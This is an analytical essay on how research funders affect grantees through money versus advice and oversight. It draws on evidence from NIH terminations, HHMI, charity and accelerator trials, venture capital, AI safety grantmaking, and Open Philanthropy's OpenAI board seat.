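The US government terminated 2,291 NIH grants in 2025, which cost researchers about $2.45 billion, according to *How the 2025 NIH grant terminations varied by researchers’ demographic groups* (Oliveira, Huang and colleagues, 2026). Before then, the NIH had rarely terminated grants except for misconduct or other serious violations, according to *The ship is going down and we are powerless*.

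Losing funding can severely damage a single lab. Michigan Public's *Researchers say the Trump administration is finding new ways to punish science* (2026) describes the empty Harvard lab of the computational biologist Sean Eddy, who estimates that losing his NIH money has set him back by a decade. Eddy, who is 60, thinks he will probably not recover. He would like a younger scientist to take over the lab, but Harvard has stopped hiring.

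The terminations are an imperfect natural experiment. Officials did not choose the grants for their scientific weakness, but they often chose them by topic or university, so a fair comparison needs similar scientists whose grants survived. CIDRAP's *NIH grant terminations had outsized effect on minority researchers, data suggest* (2026) reports that a judge's ruling in June 2025 restored some grants, so some of the losses were temporary. Researchers CIDRAP interviewed warn that even a short stoppage can damage relationships with the communities taking part in a study, and the returned money may not repair that damage.

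Much of the lost output also can't be measured yet, because papers appear long after the work behind them. Azoulay, Sadun and Scur (2026) found in *Before the Exodus?* that barely half of the young American scientists they surveyed thought they were likely to stay in academia, down 22 percentage points from six months earlier. These are intentions, and some who say they will leave may stay.

*Science under Threat?* (2026) finds that American economists' output fell relative to that of British economists after 2025, although the estimate is imprecise. The fall was no larger at universities that depend heavily on federal money. Most economists can work without a lab, so this is weak evidence about fields that need expensive equipment. However, economists at the more dependent universities used fewer of the politically sensitive words that officials had flagged, even in papers that acknowledged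 no federal funding. The fear of losing money seems to have restricted what they wrote before any cut reduced their output.

### Longer grants with fewer conditions

The Howard Hughes Medical Institute's appointments give scientists unusually stable money. Each appointment lasts five years, and the institute typically renews it at least once. If it doesn't renew, it keeps paying for two more years so the scientist can look for other support without closing the lab. A standard NIH grant typically lasts three to five years and supports a particular project with planned experiments. The institute says it funds "people, not projects", and its scientists can abandon an idea that isn't working.

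The institute also seems fairly lenient at the first review. It ended 15.5% of appointments after the first term and 28% of the remaining ones after the second. Scientists with better publication records were more likely to pass the second review, but not the first.

Azoulay, Graff Zivin and Manso compared 69 Howard Hughes investigators with 348 scientists who had won prestigious early-career prizes, weighting the prize winners to resemble the investigators. They estimate that the appointments led to 39% more papers and almost twice as many papers in the top 1% by citations. The investigators also failed more often, publishing 35% more papers that did worse than anything they had written before their appointment. They changed topics more, too. The gap in output opened only after four or five years, so a three-year evaluation would have missed it.

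The extra failures make it less likely that Howard Hughes had simply picked scientists who were about to do well. But its judges may be good at spotting people who are about to take big risks, which the researchers admit they can't rule out. Matching probably exaggerated the effect of the Nigerian business grants, and weighting could have exaggerated the effect here too.

Even if the appointments caused all of these differences, the amount of money may explain some of them. The investigators published no more papers per dollar than NIH-funded scientists. They also received detailed feedback from eminent reviewers and met other investigators every year, so the comparison partly reflects the effect of advice. Prestige probably explains less, because the appointments only slightly increased citations to the investigators' older papers. The shift towards new topics is the best evidence that the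 terms of the funding mattered. A larger grant for a fixed list of experiments would not have given the scientists the same freedom to change their plans.

### Whether AI safety groups need money most

Coefficient Giving argues that organisations need time to hire, expand and plan, so money today is worth more to them than the same amount in two years. It also expects new donors, and wants groups to be large enough by then to spend the new money well. If transformative AI is only a few years away, as Coefficient thinks it may be, a grant that arrives after a group has missed its chance to grow could be nearly useless.

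Coefficient encourages its strongest grantees to ask for more computing and higher salaries. Its new grant to Epoch AI, for example, is worth more than two and a half times as much per year as its support over the previous four years, and Epoch is roughly tripling its capacity. Money can pay for growth, but a group that triples in size does not necessarily produce three times as much useful research.

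Research on academic scientists gives some reason to doubt that money makes a large difference. *Big Science vs. Little Science* found that Canadian researchers with larger grants had more scientific impact, but that grant size explained at most 28% of the differences in impact. Even this may overstate the effect of money, because better scientists may win larger grants. But these were small grants to individual scientists, and an organisation like Redwood may need a large budget to run experiments that a single professor could not attempt.

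The effect of higher salaries depends on where the new staff come from. AI safety gains a researcher if Redwood hires someone who would otherwise have made AI systems more powerful at a large company, but the field may pay more for the same person if Redwood outbids another safety group. Coefficient writes that there are more promising projects than people to work on them, which suggests that some of the new money could raise pay.

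Others in the field think it is mainly short of grantmakers. By a rough estimate from March 2026, only 30 to 60 people worldwide investigate AI safety grants as their main work. Coefficient expects a new AI grantmaker to direct more than $30 million in the first year, and possibly more than $100 million. It thinks most of that money would otherwise sit in an account for another year. It has closed an open call for AI governance proposals, partly to give staff more time to find founders and help them start organisations.

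Critics find this hard to reconcile with the fact that several well-known groups could each use another $10 million. The Survival and Flourishing Fund recruits people for a month or two to evaluate grants, and they direct millions of dollars to groups that seem both good and short of money. If this works, a larger funder could do the same.

An established group may want money from other funders so that it doesn't depend on Coefficient. Its plans may be useful but still worse than Coefficient's other options, or it may be waiting for a busy grantmaker to look at its budget again. Only the last of these is a shortage of grantmakers. But starting a new organisation takes much more staff time than judging an existing one, so a shortage is more believable for new organisations.

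Money could still do a lot for the groups that receive it even if grantmakers were in severely short supply. An extra dollar may achieve almost nothing in a funder's account if nobody has time to give it away, but the same dollar could be very valuable to a good group waiting for funding. A shortage of founders is more worrying for the money channel, because there may then be no group to receive the dollar. A need for more grantmakers also doesn't show that their advice is valuable, since they may be needed mostly to choose who gets the money.

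### The FTX shock

In November 2022 some AI safety groups lost funding for reasons unrelated to their work. The FTX Future Fund, a charitable fund backed by the cryptocurrency exchange FTX, had started giving grants earlier that year. When FTX collapsed, the fund's staff resigned and warned that it would probably be unable to pay many of the grants it had promised.

It would be hard to compare groups that had already received their money with groups still waiting for it, because not all of the first groups kept the money. The Alignment Research Center, where the evaluation group METR began, decided to return a $1.25 million grant. Others had to worry that the bankrupt company's creditors might ask them to return their grants.

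Coefficient also invited affected groups to apply for replacement funding. If it chose the most promising ones, comparing the groups it funded with those it did not would mix the effect of money with a new selection effect. A group that carried on as before may have needed the money just as much as one that closed, but found another funder. In that case, whichever project the second funder would otherwise have supported lost that funding instead.

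## What advice and oversight from funders do

A funder's staff can change what a group does in at least four ways. They can ask for changes to a proposal before approving it, and advise the group once the work has started. They can introduce the group to people it would not otherwise meet. They can also help govern it, by tying later payments to milestones or taking a seat on its board.

A group can ignore bad advice once it has the money. Comments on a proposal that the funder hasn't approved yet are much harder to ignore, as are milestones that next year's salaries depend on. Oversight can therefore do more than advice to fix a weak plan or damage a good one.

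### What grantmakers do besides paying

In March 2026, a former grantmaker on Coefficient Giving's AI governance team described his or her two and a half years in the job. A grantmaker might question a proposal's strategy, ask for a budget that expanded one line of work and shrank another, suggest a role to hire for, or make the second half of the money depend on milestones. Grantmakers could also advise grantees on strategy, suggest people to hire, and make introductions. A colleague on the technical team wrote that he spent most of his time trying to get better proposals, for example by pitching research agendas to promising researchers.

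The former grantmaker guessed that a third of the job was something other than grantmaking. That third included advising grantees, but also hiring and managing colleagues, writing internal memos and talking to other funders. It left out some of the most influential advice, because improving a proposal counted as grantmaking. If a grantmaker with 25 grantees worked 1,800 hours a year and spent a full third of them on advice, each grantee would still get only 24 hours.

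This testimony comes from a former grantmaker who gave the advice, in an essay meant to persuade more people to become grantmakers. According to the essay, many of the most impressive successes are too sensitive to describe, so outsiders can't check them. The former grantmaker also concedes that the job rewards breadth over depth, and that people behave differently towards someone who can direct money to them.

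### A randomised trial with 454 charities

Some of the best evidence on whether this kind of help works comes from small American charities. The Compassion Capital Fund, a federal programme, paid intermediary organisations to train, advise and give small grants to non-profits serving poor communities. In *Improving Capacity among Nonprofits* (2010), Minzner, Jastrzab and colleagues studied 454 charities that had applied to ten of these intermediaries. They randomly assigned 237 to get the help and 217 to go without it for 15 months. A quarter of the charities had less than $25,000 in annual revenue, and 40% had an unpaid director.

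Charities in the control group could still find help elsewhere and attend training sessions open to everyone, so the trial compared the effect of a lot of help with the effect of a little.

| Help received over 15 months | Programme group | Control group |
|---|---|---|
| Any group training | 85% | 48% |
| Average hours of group training | 66 | 22 |
| Any one-to-one advice | 72% | 29% |
| Average hours of one-to-one advice | 43 | 15 |
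| Money from an intermediary | 78% | 9% |
| Average amount, among those that got money | $10,712 | $13,821 |

The programme group improved more than the control group in all five areas the researchers measured: organisational development, programmes, fundraising, leadership and links with the community. For example, the share of charities with a written strategic plan rose from 43% to 64% in the programme group, and from 45% to 53% in the control group. In each of the five areas, luck alone would produce a difference as large as the one measured in about one in a thousand trials, or fewer.

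The gains were much more consistent for plans than for actions. The researchers asked 20 questions about how far a charity had got in working on a problem, from knowing that it should do something to being satisfied with the result. The programme group made significantly more progress on 19 of them. The researchers also used 120 measures that were more concrete, such as whether a charity had a fundraising plan or kept electronic records. Only 30 of these showed a significant difference, although about six would have done so by chance. The answers all came from the charities themselves, and the researchers warn that some may have exaggerated how much they had changed, which is easier to do about progress on a plan than about whether a bookkeeping system exists.

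Some of the concrete gains also come close to measuring the help itself. The share of charities that had recently assessed their own strengths and needs rose by 27 percentage points more in the programme group. But an assessment was the first thing the intermediaries provided, and seven of the ten gave it only to the programme group. More staff went to training courses partly because the programme ran them. The strategic plans are better evidence, although consultants may have written some of them.

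Fundraising is a more useful test because it depends on people outside the charity. Among charities that had never received federal money, 19% of the programme group had some by the end, compared with 8% of the control group. The programme group also applied to more foundations and was more likely to find new sources of funding. However, its average income from state and local government grants fell from about $50,000 to $10,000, while the control group's hardly changed. The other measures of grant money received showed no significant difference. The help seems to have made charities apply more widely, but there is little sign that it increased their income.

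Minzner and colleagues found no significant increase in the number of people the charities served, and they did not evaluate whether services improved or clients were better off. Fifteen months may be too short for better management to make a charity more useful. An AI safety funder would have the same problem if it advised a research group for a year and then counted its management procedures, because the group could have better budgets and a more active board without doing better research.

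The trial also doesn't separate the effects of advice and money, because most charities in the programme group got both. They could not spend the grants on services for clients, so they bought things like computers, accounting software and consultants' time, which means some of the money paid for more advice. But the share of charities that thought they had enough computers rose from 28% to 63%, and advice is unlikely to explain much of that increase.

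The researchers found no difference in improvement between charities advised by the six intermediaries with experience of running the programme and those advised by the four without. With only ten intermediaries, they could easily have missed one. Experience of running a grant programme is also different from knowing a grantee's field, which is what an AI safety researcher would probably want from an adviser.

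### Whether the subject of the help matters

If advice works because of what it teaches, help with fundraising should increase a non-profit's income more than other kinds of help. Lewis Faulk and Mandi Stewart tested this with the records of the Meyer Foundation, a funder in Washington, DC. They tracked the finances of more than 400 non-profits that had applied to the foundation over 12 years, following each for three years after the decision. NC State's *For Nonprofits, Even Non-Finance ‘Capacity Grants’ Stimulate Financial Growth* reports that 184 of them received capacity-building grants, which are meant to strengthen the organisation, and that those non-profits grew by around 10% over the three years.

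Some of the grants paid for financial improvements, such as hiring a grant writer or drawing up a fundraising plan. Others paid for work such as developing the charity's board or leaders. According to American University's *Research Partnership Shows Impact of Capacity-Building Grants*, the financial grants did no more for growth than the others. The figures came from the non-profits' tax forms, so they are more trustworthy than survey answers. The number of recipients is less certain, because the foundation's own account, *Groundbreaking study shows positive impact of Meyer’s capacity-building grants* (Myers, 2017), gives 260.

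Stewart suggests that a grant, whatever it is for, may act as a seal of approval that makes the charity more attractive to other funders. There are other possible explanations for the result. A stronger board might be as good at raising money as a new grant writer. A charity that had already planned to pay for training could use the grant for that and spend its own money on fundraising. The foundation didn't assign the grants at random, so it may also have picked charities that were about to grow.

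The comparison between types of grant has a selection problem too. Charities that are bad at raising money are probably the most likely to ask for help with it. Suppose they would have grown by 2% without a grant, while those that asked for help with their boards would have grown by 6%. If both then grew by 10%, the two types of grant would look equally good, but the fundraising grants would have added 8 percentage points and the board grants only 4.

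### Why satisfied grantees are weak evidence

Funders usually judge their advice by asking grantees whether they liked it. In 2008, the Center for Effective Philanthropy, an American research group, used this kind of evidence in an influential report on what foundations provide besides money. The report was based partly on a survey of the grantees of 148 foundations, according to the Chronicle of Philanthropy's *Grant Makers Still Lag In Providing Essential Support, New Reports Find* (2008).

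The Center listed 14 kinds of help, from advice on strategy to the use of the foundation's rooms. Pro Bono Australia's *Foundations Making a Difference* (2009) reports that 44% of a typical large foundation's grantees got some help, generally of two or three kinds. That amount seemed to be ineffective. Grantees were substantially more positive than those with no help only if they got a comprehensive package, with eight or nine kinds on average, or help that focused mainly on their field. About one grantee in ten got one or the other.

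A funder may be right to advise a few grantees thoroughly and leave the rest alone, but the Center did not find out whether the grantees it studied achieved more. "Ineffective" here means that they were not much happier with their funder.

Grantees who got a lot of help also tended to get a lot of money. According to a summary of the Center for Effective Philanthropy's *More than Money* (2016), foundations that provided the most intensive help typically made grants of more than $100,000 and had fewer than 30 active grants for each person managing them. Those that provided little or no help often made grants of less than $25,000 and had close to 80 active grants per person. Grantees who got more help could therefore like their funders more because of the larger grants, even if the advice was useless.

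Few funders checked for more than satisfaction with their help. *Data Point* (Buteau, 2012) reports the Center's survey of 98 foundation heads and 103 programme officers. Only about a third said that they always followed up to learn what their help had done, and only 10% of that third looked for evidence that something had changed, which would be about seven of the 201 people surveyed.

Grantees are likely to rate a funder's help too generously, because they usually want another grant and the funder may know who gave which score. The Wallace Foundation, for example, makes accepting its help a condition of some grants. According to *Providing Assistance Beyond the Grant* (McCoy, 2015), the foundation then asks grantees to rate the value of that help from 1 to 5 in their progress reports. Even honest grantees can only guess how they would have done without the help.

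The Overdeck Family Foundation, an American education funder, has paid for more than 200 projects to strengthen its grantees since 2020. Lucy Brainard writes in the Stanford Social Innovation Review that when the foundation checked again 6–12 months after the projects, some with high satisfaction scores had led to no lasting change in how the grantee worked. The foundation stopped using some of the providers. Brainard also reports that grantees' reach rose by 125% on average and their earned revenue by 114%, but she does not credit the projects alone, and some of the gains may be a selection effect.

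### Asking founders about their progress

An experiment by Michael Leatherbee, Juanita Gonzalez-Uribe and Edgar Kausel measured satisfaction and results separately among 361 new firms at the accelerator Start-Up Chile. All the founders went to monthly meetings for six months, alternating between a small group of other founders and a panel of industry experts. Half of the founders, chosen at random, also had to name their most important tasks for the next month at each meeting and report on the tasks they had named at the last one.

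Innovation Growth Lab's *Should entrepreneurs be supervised?* (2022) reports that supervised founders committed to 2.8 times as many tasks as the others. They also felt more supervised and more committed to carrying out the tasks. But their firms did no better on average, and the researchers concluded that this sort of supervision was not a good use of time.

Even so, the founders who had to answer the questions liked the meetings more. They said the expert panels helped them plan and focus, while founders in the control group found the same panels frustrating. The first group also thought the accelerator had given them much more support to expand abroad, although everyone had received the same support. A funder that relied on a satisfaction survey would have believed the questions worked and kept them.

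The average may hide two different effects. *Better flee from freedom?* (Leatherbee, Gonzalez-Uribe and Kausel, 2023) reports that the questions seemed to help founders with less formal education but to do nothing for more educated founders, or even harm them. The more educated founders nevertheless wanted more of this supervision than the less educated ones did. The researchers found this pattern only after the main analysis, and a later version of the paper, *Structured Accountability and New Venture Performance* (2024), calls the evidence suggestive. If the pattern is real, it is a reason to doubt that regular progress reports help AI safety researchers much, since many of them have advanced degrees.

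The trial is weaker evidence about groups that nobody checks on at all, because founders in the control group still had to face their peers and a panel of experts. Those founders volunteered an average of 1.4 tasks per meeting. The questions may have added little because the meetings already had most of the effect.

The benefits of advice can also be easy to miss if its main effect is to end weak projects. *Learning to Quit?* reports a randomised trial with 553 American start-ups, in which training made founders more likely to close their firms. The surviving firms raised more money than those in the control group.

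### When investors can visit more easily

Venture capitalists, who buy shares in young companies, supervise much more closely than most foundations do. Companies with involved investors often do well, but this may be because investors spend their time on the most promising ones. *The Impact of Venture Capital Monitoring*, by Bernstein, Giroud and Townsend, addresses this problem by studying new airline routes. These make it easier for investors to visit companies they have already chosen, so they change how involved investors are without changing which companies they chose.

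Suppose one company in Austin has a lead investor in Boston and another has one in Denver. An airline then starts flying directly from Boston to Austin. Both companies share Austin's economy and can use the new flight to reach customers in Boston, but only the first has an investor who can now visit more easily. If the first company starts to do better than the second, the investor's involvement is a likely cause. The researchers also allowed for changes in the investor's city, in case a boom in Boston had led to both the new route and more money for Boston's investors.

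The study covered 22,986 American companies between 1977 and 2006. In 1,131 cases, a new route shortened the round trip between a company and its lead investor, by an average of 126 minutes. These companies then produced 3.1% more patents, and each patent received 5.8% more citations. Their chance of going public rose by 1.0%. The effects came mainly from shorter journeys for the lead investor, who usually does most of the supervising. Shorter journeys for the other investors, who mostly provide money, made much less difference.

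These effects are small, but they came from a small change. Saving two hours on a journey might lead to a few more visits a year, and having an involved investor at all could matter much more. The researchers also surveyed 306 venture capitalists to check that flights lead to visits, and almost 90% said they would visit a company more often if there were a direct flight.

This is the strongest evidence here that a funder's involvement can improve results, rather than just procedures or satisfaction. It does not show what the investors did when they arrived. They might have given technical advice, introduced the company to customers, noticed that a manager was failing, or decided to invest more. If they invested more, some of the effect would come from the money.

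It is also uncertain how much of this would carry over to AI safety. A venture capitalist owns part of the company and makes money if it succeeds, so they have a strong incentive to give good advice and stop giving bad advice. Lead investors often sit on the board as well, and can act on what they learn. A grantmaker usually has no shares or vote, and may not find out for years whether the advice was right. This might also help explain why visits from investors did more than monthly questions in Chile, although nobody has compared the two directly.

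### Open Philanthropy's seat on OpenAI's board

In March 2017 Coefficient Giving, then called Open Philanthropy, recommended a grant of $30 million over three years to OpenAI, which was a non-profit research laboratory less than two years old. Holden Karnofsky, Open Philanthropy's executive director, would join OpenAI's board and oversee its safety and governance work with one other director. OpenAI had asked about funding for safety research, and Open Philanthropy replied with this larger proposal.

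Open Philanthropy (2017) expected "the primary benefits of this grant to stem from our partnership with OpenAI", more than from the money itself. It thought that OpenAI might become extraordinarily important if transformative AI arrived within 20 years, and it wanted a say in how the laboratory approached safety. Karnofsky planned to visit about once a week and expected to argue for research on alignment (making AI systems do what people intend), serious analysis of future policy problems, and high-quality basic research.

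Open Philanthropy also expected its partnership with OpenAI to improve its understanding of AI research and help it form relationships with leading researchers. If that made its later grants better, some of the benefit would have gone to groups unconnected to OpenAI, and a study of OpenAI alone would miss it.

Karnofsky already had close ties to OpenAI. Two of its researchers, Dario Amodei and Paul Christiano, were technical advisers to Open Philanthropy and lived in the same house as him, and he was engaged to Amodei's sister Daniela. Open Philanthropy disclosed all of this. The ties created a conflict of interest, and they also make the effect of the grant harder to judge, because Karnofsky might have had some influence on OpenAI without it.

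The writer Ben Hoffman thought that OpenAI gave Open Philanthropy a board seat mainly to gain its endorsement. OpenAI's founding donors had pledged about $1 billion, so Open Philanthropy's $30 million was only 3% of what OpenAI expected to have. Hoffman (2017), in *An OpenAI board seat is surprisingly expensive*, argued that OpenAI would not give up a board seat for so little money unless it was also getting something else, most obviously endorsement. He worried that a year later, someone deciding where to put resources would see OpenAI among Open Philanthropy's AI safety grants and take that as approval. He believed that OpenAI was making AI more dangerous, so in his view the credibility it gained from the grant would do harm.

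Readers of Hoffman's essay objected that OpenAI had famous founders and many talented recruits, so it hardly needed anyone's approval. They also pointed out that pledged money is not the same as money received, and that $30 million might have mattered more than it seemed. Hoffman replied that this made the grant look worse, because it would then have helped a dangerous organisation grow.

Hoffman's argument from the low price is weaker than it looks. New organisations often give board seats to major backers, and OpenAI may simply have wanted Karnofsky's advice. Hoffman also had no example of anyone the endorsement had persuaded. But his reply identifies a problem for anyone who shares his view of OpenAI. On that view, the money did harm if it made any difference, and otherwise nearly all the benefit depended on what Karnofsky could achieve on the board.

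A later defender of the grant, who had reviewed messages from 2016 and talked to Karnofsky, thought the money had made little difference to OpenAI's survival. Without it, OpenAI would probably have looked for its next investors sooner. On the board, Karnofsky had encouraged the other leaders to spend time on safety and governance. The defender was unsure how much could legally be made public, and added that it is hard to show what any one board member has changed.

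A director who talks colleagues out of a bad decision leaves little evidence of it, and the colleagues might have changed their minds anyway. However, the same could be said if the board seat had achieved nothing. Another participant in the discussion recalled an Open Philanthropy employee saying that the seat had led to good changes that a confidentiality agreement kept secret. Outsiders can't check this second-hand account.

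Open Philanthropy promised to review its three-year partnership with OpenAI informally every year and more thoroughly at the end. It planned to assess whether the partnership had led to concrete differences in what OpenAI did, and whether OpenAI seemed to be reducing the risks from AI. Magnuson (2022), in *Did OpenPhil ever publish their in-depth review of their three-year OpenAI grant?*, searched for the final review two years after it was due and could not find one. Open Philanthropy may have completed the review privately, but does not seem to have published it.

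Discussing the grant on the Dwarkesh Podcast (*Holden Karnofsky — History's most important century*), Karnofsky said the seat had been a chance to help with OpenAI's governance at a crucial early stage. He agreed that faster AI progress is bad, all else being equal, because it leaves less time to prepare, but he thought OpenAI had also done good things and set some important precedents. OpenAI could have set those precedents without him, so they do not show what the seat achieved.

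Karnofsky left OpenAI's board in 2021, citing a possible conflict of interest because his wife, Daniela Amodei, had co-founded the rival laboratory Anthropic. Helen Toner, who had once worked at Open Philanthropy, joined the board that year, but Open Philanthropy does not seem to have kept a formal right to a seat. In November 2023, Toner and other directors dismissed OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman. Most of the staff threatened to leave, Altman returned within days, and Toner lost her seat.

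## Money and advice tested separately and together

OpenAI got Open Philanthropy's money and Karnofsky's oversight together, so nobody can say what either would have done alone. A few programmes have given some people only money or only advice. The one most like a funder of new organisations is Start-Up Chile, the government accelerator where founders had to report on their monthly tasks.

### Start-Up Chile's two cut-offs

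Start-Up Chile brings around 100 young firms at a time to Santiago for six months. Each gets a desk in a shared office and about $40,000, half on arrival and half three months later if the firm still exists. Two months in, founders can compete for a place in what Gonzalez-Uribe and Leatherbee call the entrepreneurship school. About four in five apply, and roughly a fifth of applicants get in.

The school's members have half-hour monthly meetings with staff, other founders and industry experts, where they set goals and are held accountable for them. They also represent the programme at public events, meet famous guests such as Apple co-founder Steve Wozniak, and appear on the programme's website and in its news releases.

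Both stages of selection have a cut-off, so the researchers could use regression discontinuity twice. For admission, outside judges rank the applicants and a government committee usually takes the top 100. Of 3,258 applicants in seven cohorts, 616 took part. For the school, judges score a five-minute pitch out of 5, and staff tend to reject anyone below 3.6. Founders did not know about this informal rule. Over four cohorts, 276 firms pitched and 59 got in.

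Neither rule was strict, because some high-ranked applicants turned down their offers and lower-ranked ones took their places. Ranking just above the admission line therefore raised a firm's chance of taking part by only about 17 percentage points. The researchers allowed for this by dividing the jump in results at the line by the jump in participation. If firms just above the line were 1 percentage point more likely to raise outside money, the estimated effect of taking part would be about 6 percentage points (1 ÷ 0.17). The division also makes any random error about six times as large.

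When the researchers compared applicants just above and below the admission line, they found that cash and office space had no significant effect on fundraising, staff numbers or survival, although participants were 5.6 percentage points more likely to raise outside capital than rejected applicants with similar characteristics. The school seemed to help much more. The researchers estimate that it raised a firm's chance of finding outside capital by 21 percentage points and led to roughly one more employee. They conclude that accelerators should put more resources into combining schooling with cash and office space, instead of providing cash and space alone.

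The estimates are too imprecise to support that conclusion firmly. One of the main estimates is that cash and office space increased the chance of raising capital by 5 percentage points, with a 95% interval from −15 to +25. For the school, the interval runs from −2 to +44. These results are consistent with the cash helping as much as the school, and also with the school having no effect. Gonzalez-Uribe and Leatherbee doubt that a lack of data explains the result for cash, partly because their estimates are often negative or close to zero and change sign with the method, but noisy estimates of a modest benefit would show the same pattern.

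The result for the school also depends on very few firms. Removing any one of nine particular firms makes the effect on fundraising insignificant, even at the lenient 10% level. In a survey of participants, the estimated gain was larger, at 46 points. When the researchers looked only at firms closer to the line or fitted a more flexible curve, the estimate fell to between 20 and 24 points and was no longer significant.

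They also report that the school tripled the average amount firms raised, from $37,000 to $112,000. The figure comes from an estimate of 3.0 on a logarithmic scale, where a firm that raised nothing counts as 0 and a firm that raised $1 million counts as 13.8. A 21-point higher chance of raising $1 million would add 2.9 by itself, so the tripling may add little to the first result.

### Whether the school taught founders or promoted them

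Even if the school worked, its advice may not be the reason, because members also got publicity and the status of having been picked twice. The researchers name certification as one possible explanation. In the notation used earlier, the comparison is close to Y(1, 1, 1) − Y(1, 0, 0), the joint effect of advice and credibility on firms that already have money. No firm attended the school without also getting the cash, so the study can't show whether the two are complementary. Subtracting the effect of cash from the effect of the school wouldn't show this either, because the cash estimate is for firms that barely got into the programme and the school estimate is for firms that barely got into the school.

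Some details favour credibility as the explanation. The school seemed to increase outside investment and Facebook likes, which the researchers used as a measure of market traction, but it had no detectable effect on survival, or on sales in the survey of participants. Investors and Facebook users may both respond to publicity, whereas better management should eventually increase sales. The half-hour monthly meetings over the programme's remaining four months also added up to only a few hours. Accountability is unlikely to explain much either, given the results of the randomised trial at the same accelerator. Introductions to investors might explain more, but they also carry an endorsement.

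Researchers have also proposed other explanations for how accelerators help. Hallen, Bingham and Cohen, cited by Gonzalez-Uribe and Leatherbee, argue that start-ups learn indirectly from the experience of others connected to the accelerator. Others think accelerators mainly help founders find out sooner whether their idea is any good. Strong firms would then succeed sooner and weak ones would close sooner, which could leave the average survival rate unchanged.

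### Three trials that take the bundle apart

Studies in poorer countries have separated the effects of money and advice more cleanly by randomly assigning who got each. *Consulting and Capital Experiments with Microenterprise Tailors in Ghana* (Karlan, Knight and Udry, 2014) reports a factorial trial with 160 tailors and seamstresses in Accra. Some got a year of advice from Ernst & Young consultants, some a grant of 200 cedis (about $133), some both and some neither.

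*Business training and female enterprise start-up, growth, and dynamics* (de Mel, McKenzie and Woodruff, 2014) tested a widely used business course in Sri Lanka, with and without a cash grant. It followed women who already ran small businesses and women who wanted to start one for two years.

*Unpacking a multi-faceted program to build sustainable income for the very poor*, by Banerjee, Karlan and colleagues, reports the third trial, which tested a "graduation" programme for very poor households in Ghana. According to Innovations for Poverty Action (2024), a standard graduation programme combines cash to live on, a productive asset such as livestock, training, coaching and access to savings. In this trial, some households received the whole package, some only the asset, and some only a savings account with a collection service.

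| Trial | What people got | Effect | How long it lasted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tailors in Accra (Karlan and colleagues) | Advice | Monthly income up 1 cedi, from 146 in the control group (not significant) | New business habits had mostly gone a year after the advice ended |
| | Grant | Income down 45 cedis | Still lower 14 months after the grant |
| | Both | Income down 23 cedis (not significant) | Lower still by the final survey |
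| Women with businesses in Sri Lanka (de Mel and colleagues) | Training | No gain in profits | No gain over two years |
| | Training and grant | Large gain in profits | First eight months, gone in the second year |
| Very poor households in Ghana (Banerjee and colleagues) | Whole programme | Higher income and more assets | Still there a year after the programme ended |
| | Asset only | Did not match the whole programme | No lasting gain of that kind |
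| | Savings account only | Similar to the whole programme | Short-lived |

The tailors' results are surprising because both kinds of help worked as intended at first. After six months, tailors with a consultant were 45 percentage points more likely to keep financial records, which only 17% of all the tailors had done before. Two months after the grants, tailors who received only money had invested 179 cedis more than the control group in what they had earlier said they would buy. Karlan and colleagues designed the trial hoping that one of the treatments would transform the businesses, but none raised average income.

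On average, tailors who got both money and advice earned 22 cedis a month more than those who got only the grant, while advice alone added 1 cedi. Advice therefore added an estimated 21 cedis more when combined with the grant, but with only about 40 tailors in each group, chance could easily produce a difference of that size. By the final survey the order had reversed, and tailors who got both had fallen 98 cedis behind the control group, compared with 75 cedis for those who got only the grant.

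Karlan and colleagues think the tailors were experimenting. Few people know how well they could run a larger business until they try, and a grant or a consultant makes trying easier. Most find they can't do it profitably and return to how they worked before, while a few do very well. Two women who received both a grant and consulting illustrate this. One began sewing clothes to sell from her shop, hired a second employee and raised her monthly profits from 90 to 333 cedis. The other stopped keeping records, never bought the padlock her kiosk needed and hardly worked while she mourned her mother. Her profits rose by 50 cedis, less than half the control group's average increase.

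This explanation is plausible, but the researchers arrived at it after the results had surprised them. *Hoping to Win, Expected to Lose* compares the theory with 19 other experiments and finds only mixed support. The harm from the grants may also be partly due to chance. The 95% interval for the grant alone runs from a loss of about 89 cedis a month to a loss of 2, and another experiment in the same city at about the same time found that grants changed profits by between zero and 14%.

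The consultants' time was also expensive. Each tailor got about ten hours, which would have cost $750 at the firm's normal rate, more than five times the grant. The tailors said they would pay about $4 an hour on average for more, even though they had earned nothing extra from the advice. The researchers suspect that the tailors liked their consultant or hoped a polite answer would bring more free help or perhaps cash.

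The Sri Lankan trial is better evidence for combining money with training, since only the women who got both earned more. But no group got only a grant, so the money alone may have caused the gain. Karlan and colleagues mention three earlier studies, one of them by the Sri Lankan team, in which grants to women's businesses had smaller returns than grants to men's, and the women's returns were often indistinguishable from zero. If that was also true of the women in this trial, the training must have helped them use the money. This is an inference from different samples, though, and the gain soon disappeared.

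The anti-poverty trial shows that one component of a bundle can achieve much less than the whole bundle, but it doesn't show which of the missing components mattered. Households that got only the asset went without coaching, training, a savings collection service and cash to live on. The missing savings service probably doesn't explain the gap, because J-PAL (2023), a research network that runs trials on poverty, reports that the programme had similar effects on income and assets without it. No group got training and coaching alone. Only 164 households got the asset alone, according to J-PAL's *Graduating the Ultra-Poor in Ghana*.

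Two larger trials are designed to fill these gaps. One, also in Ghana, assigns 7,696 households to seven groups, according to J-PAL. One group gets the full programme, and another gets everything except the coaching visits, which cuts the cost by about 30%. Both get the money, so only the advice differs. The other trial, in Uganda, keeps the coaching and varies the asset. Innovations for Poverty Action lists one group of 2,200 participants who get individual coaching and the asset, and another 2,200 who get the coaching without it.

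### Why the results differ

Recipients' skills probably explain some of the differences. The tailors were a random sample from eight neighbourhoods, and many may not have wanted to run a bigger business. Start-Up Chile's founders had beaten most other applicants and then pitched successfully. The winners of the Nigerian business-plan competition were also selected, but those with higher scores gained no more than the others, so it may be enough to find people who want to grow their business and have a workable plan. According to J-PAL's summary of the tailors' trial, it is difficult to identify in advance the few who would benefit.

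The size of the grant matters too. The Nigerian winners got about $50,000 each, which could pay several workers. The tailors got $133, which was less than two months' income for the average business and would buy one mechanical sewing machine. A second machine is little use to a tailor who already has time to serve every customer. But size can't be the whole explanation, because Start-Up Chile's $40,000 had no detectable effect by itself.

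More hours of advice do not seem to lead to better results across these studies. The tailors probably got more advice than members of the Chilean school but gained less. The subject of the advice, and how much the recipient could do with it, may matter more. Karlan and colleagues point to trials in Mexico and India where one-to-one consulting had strong positive effects, but on much larger firms, where organising stock or staff better saves more money than it would in a kiosk with one seamstress.

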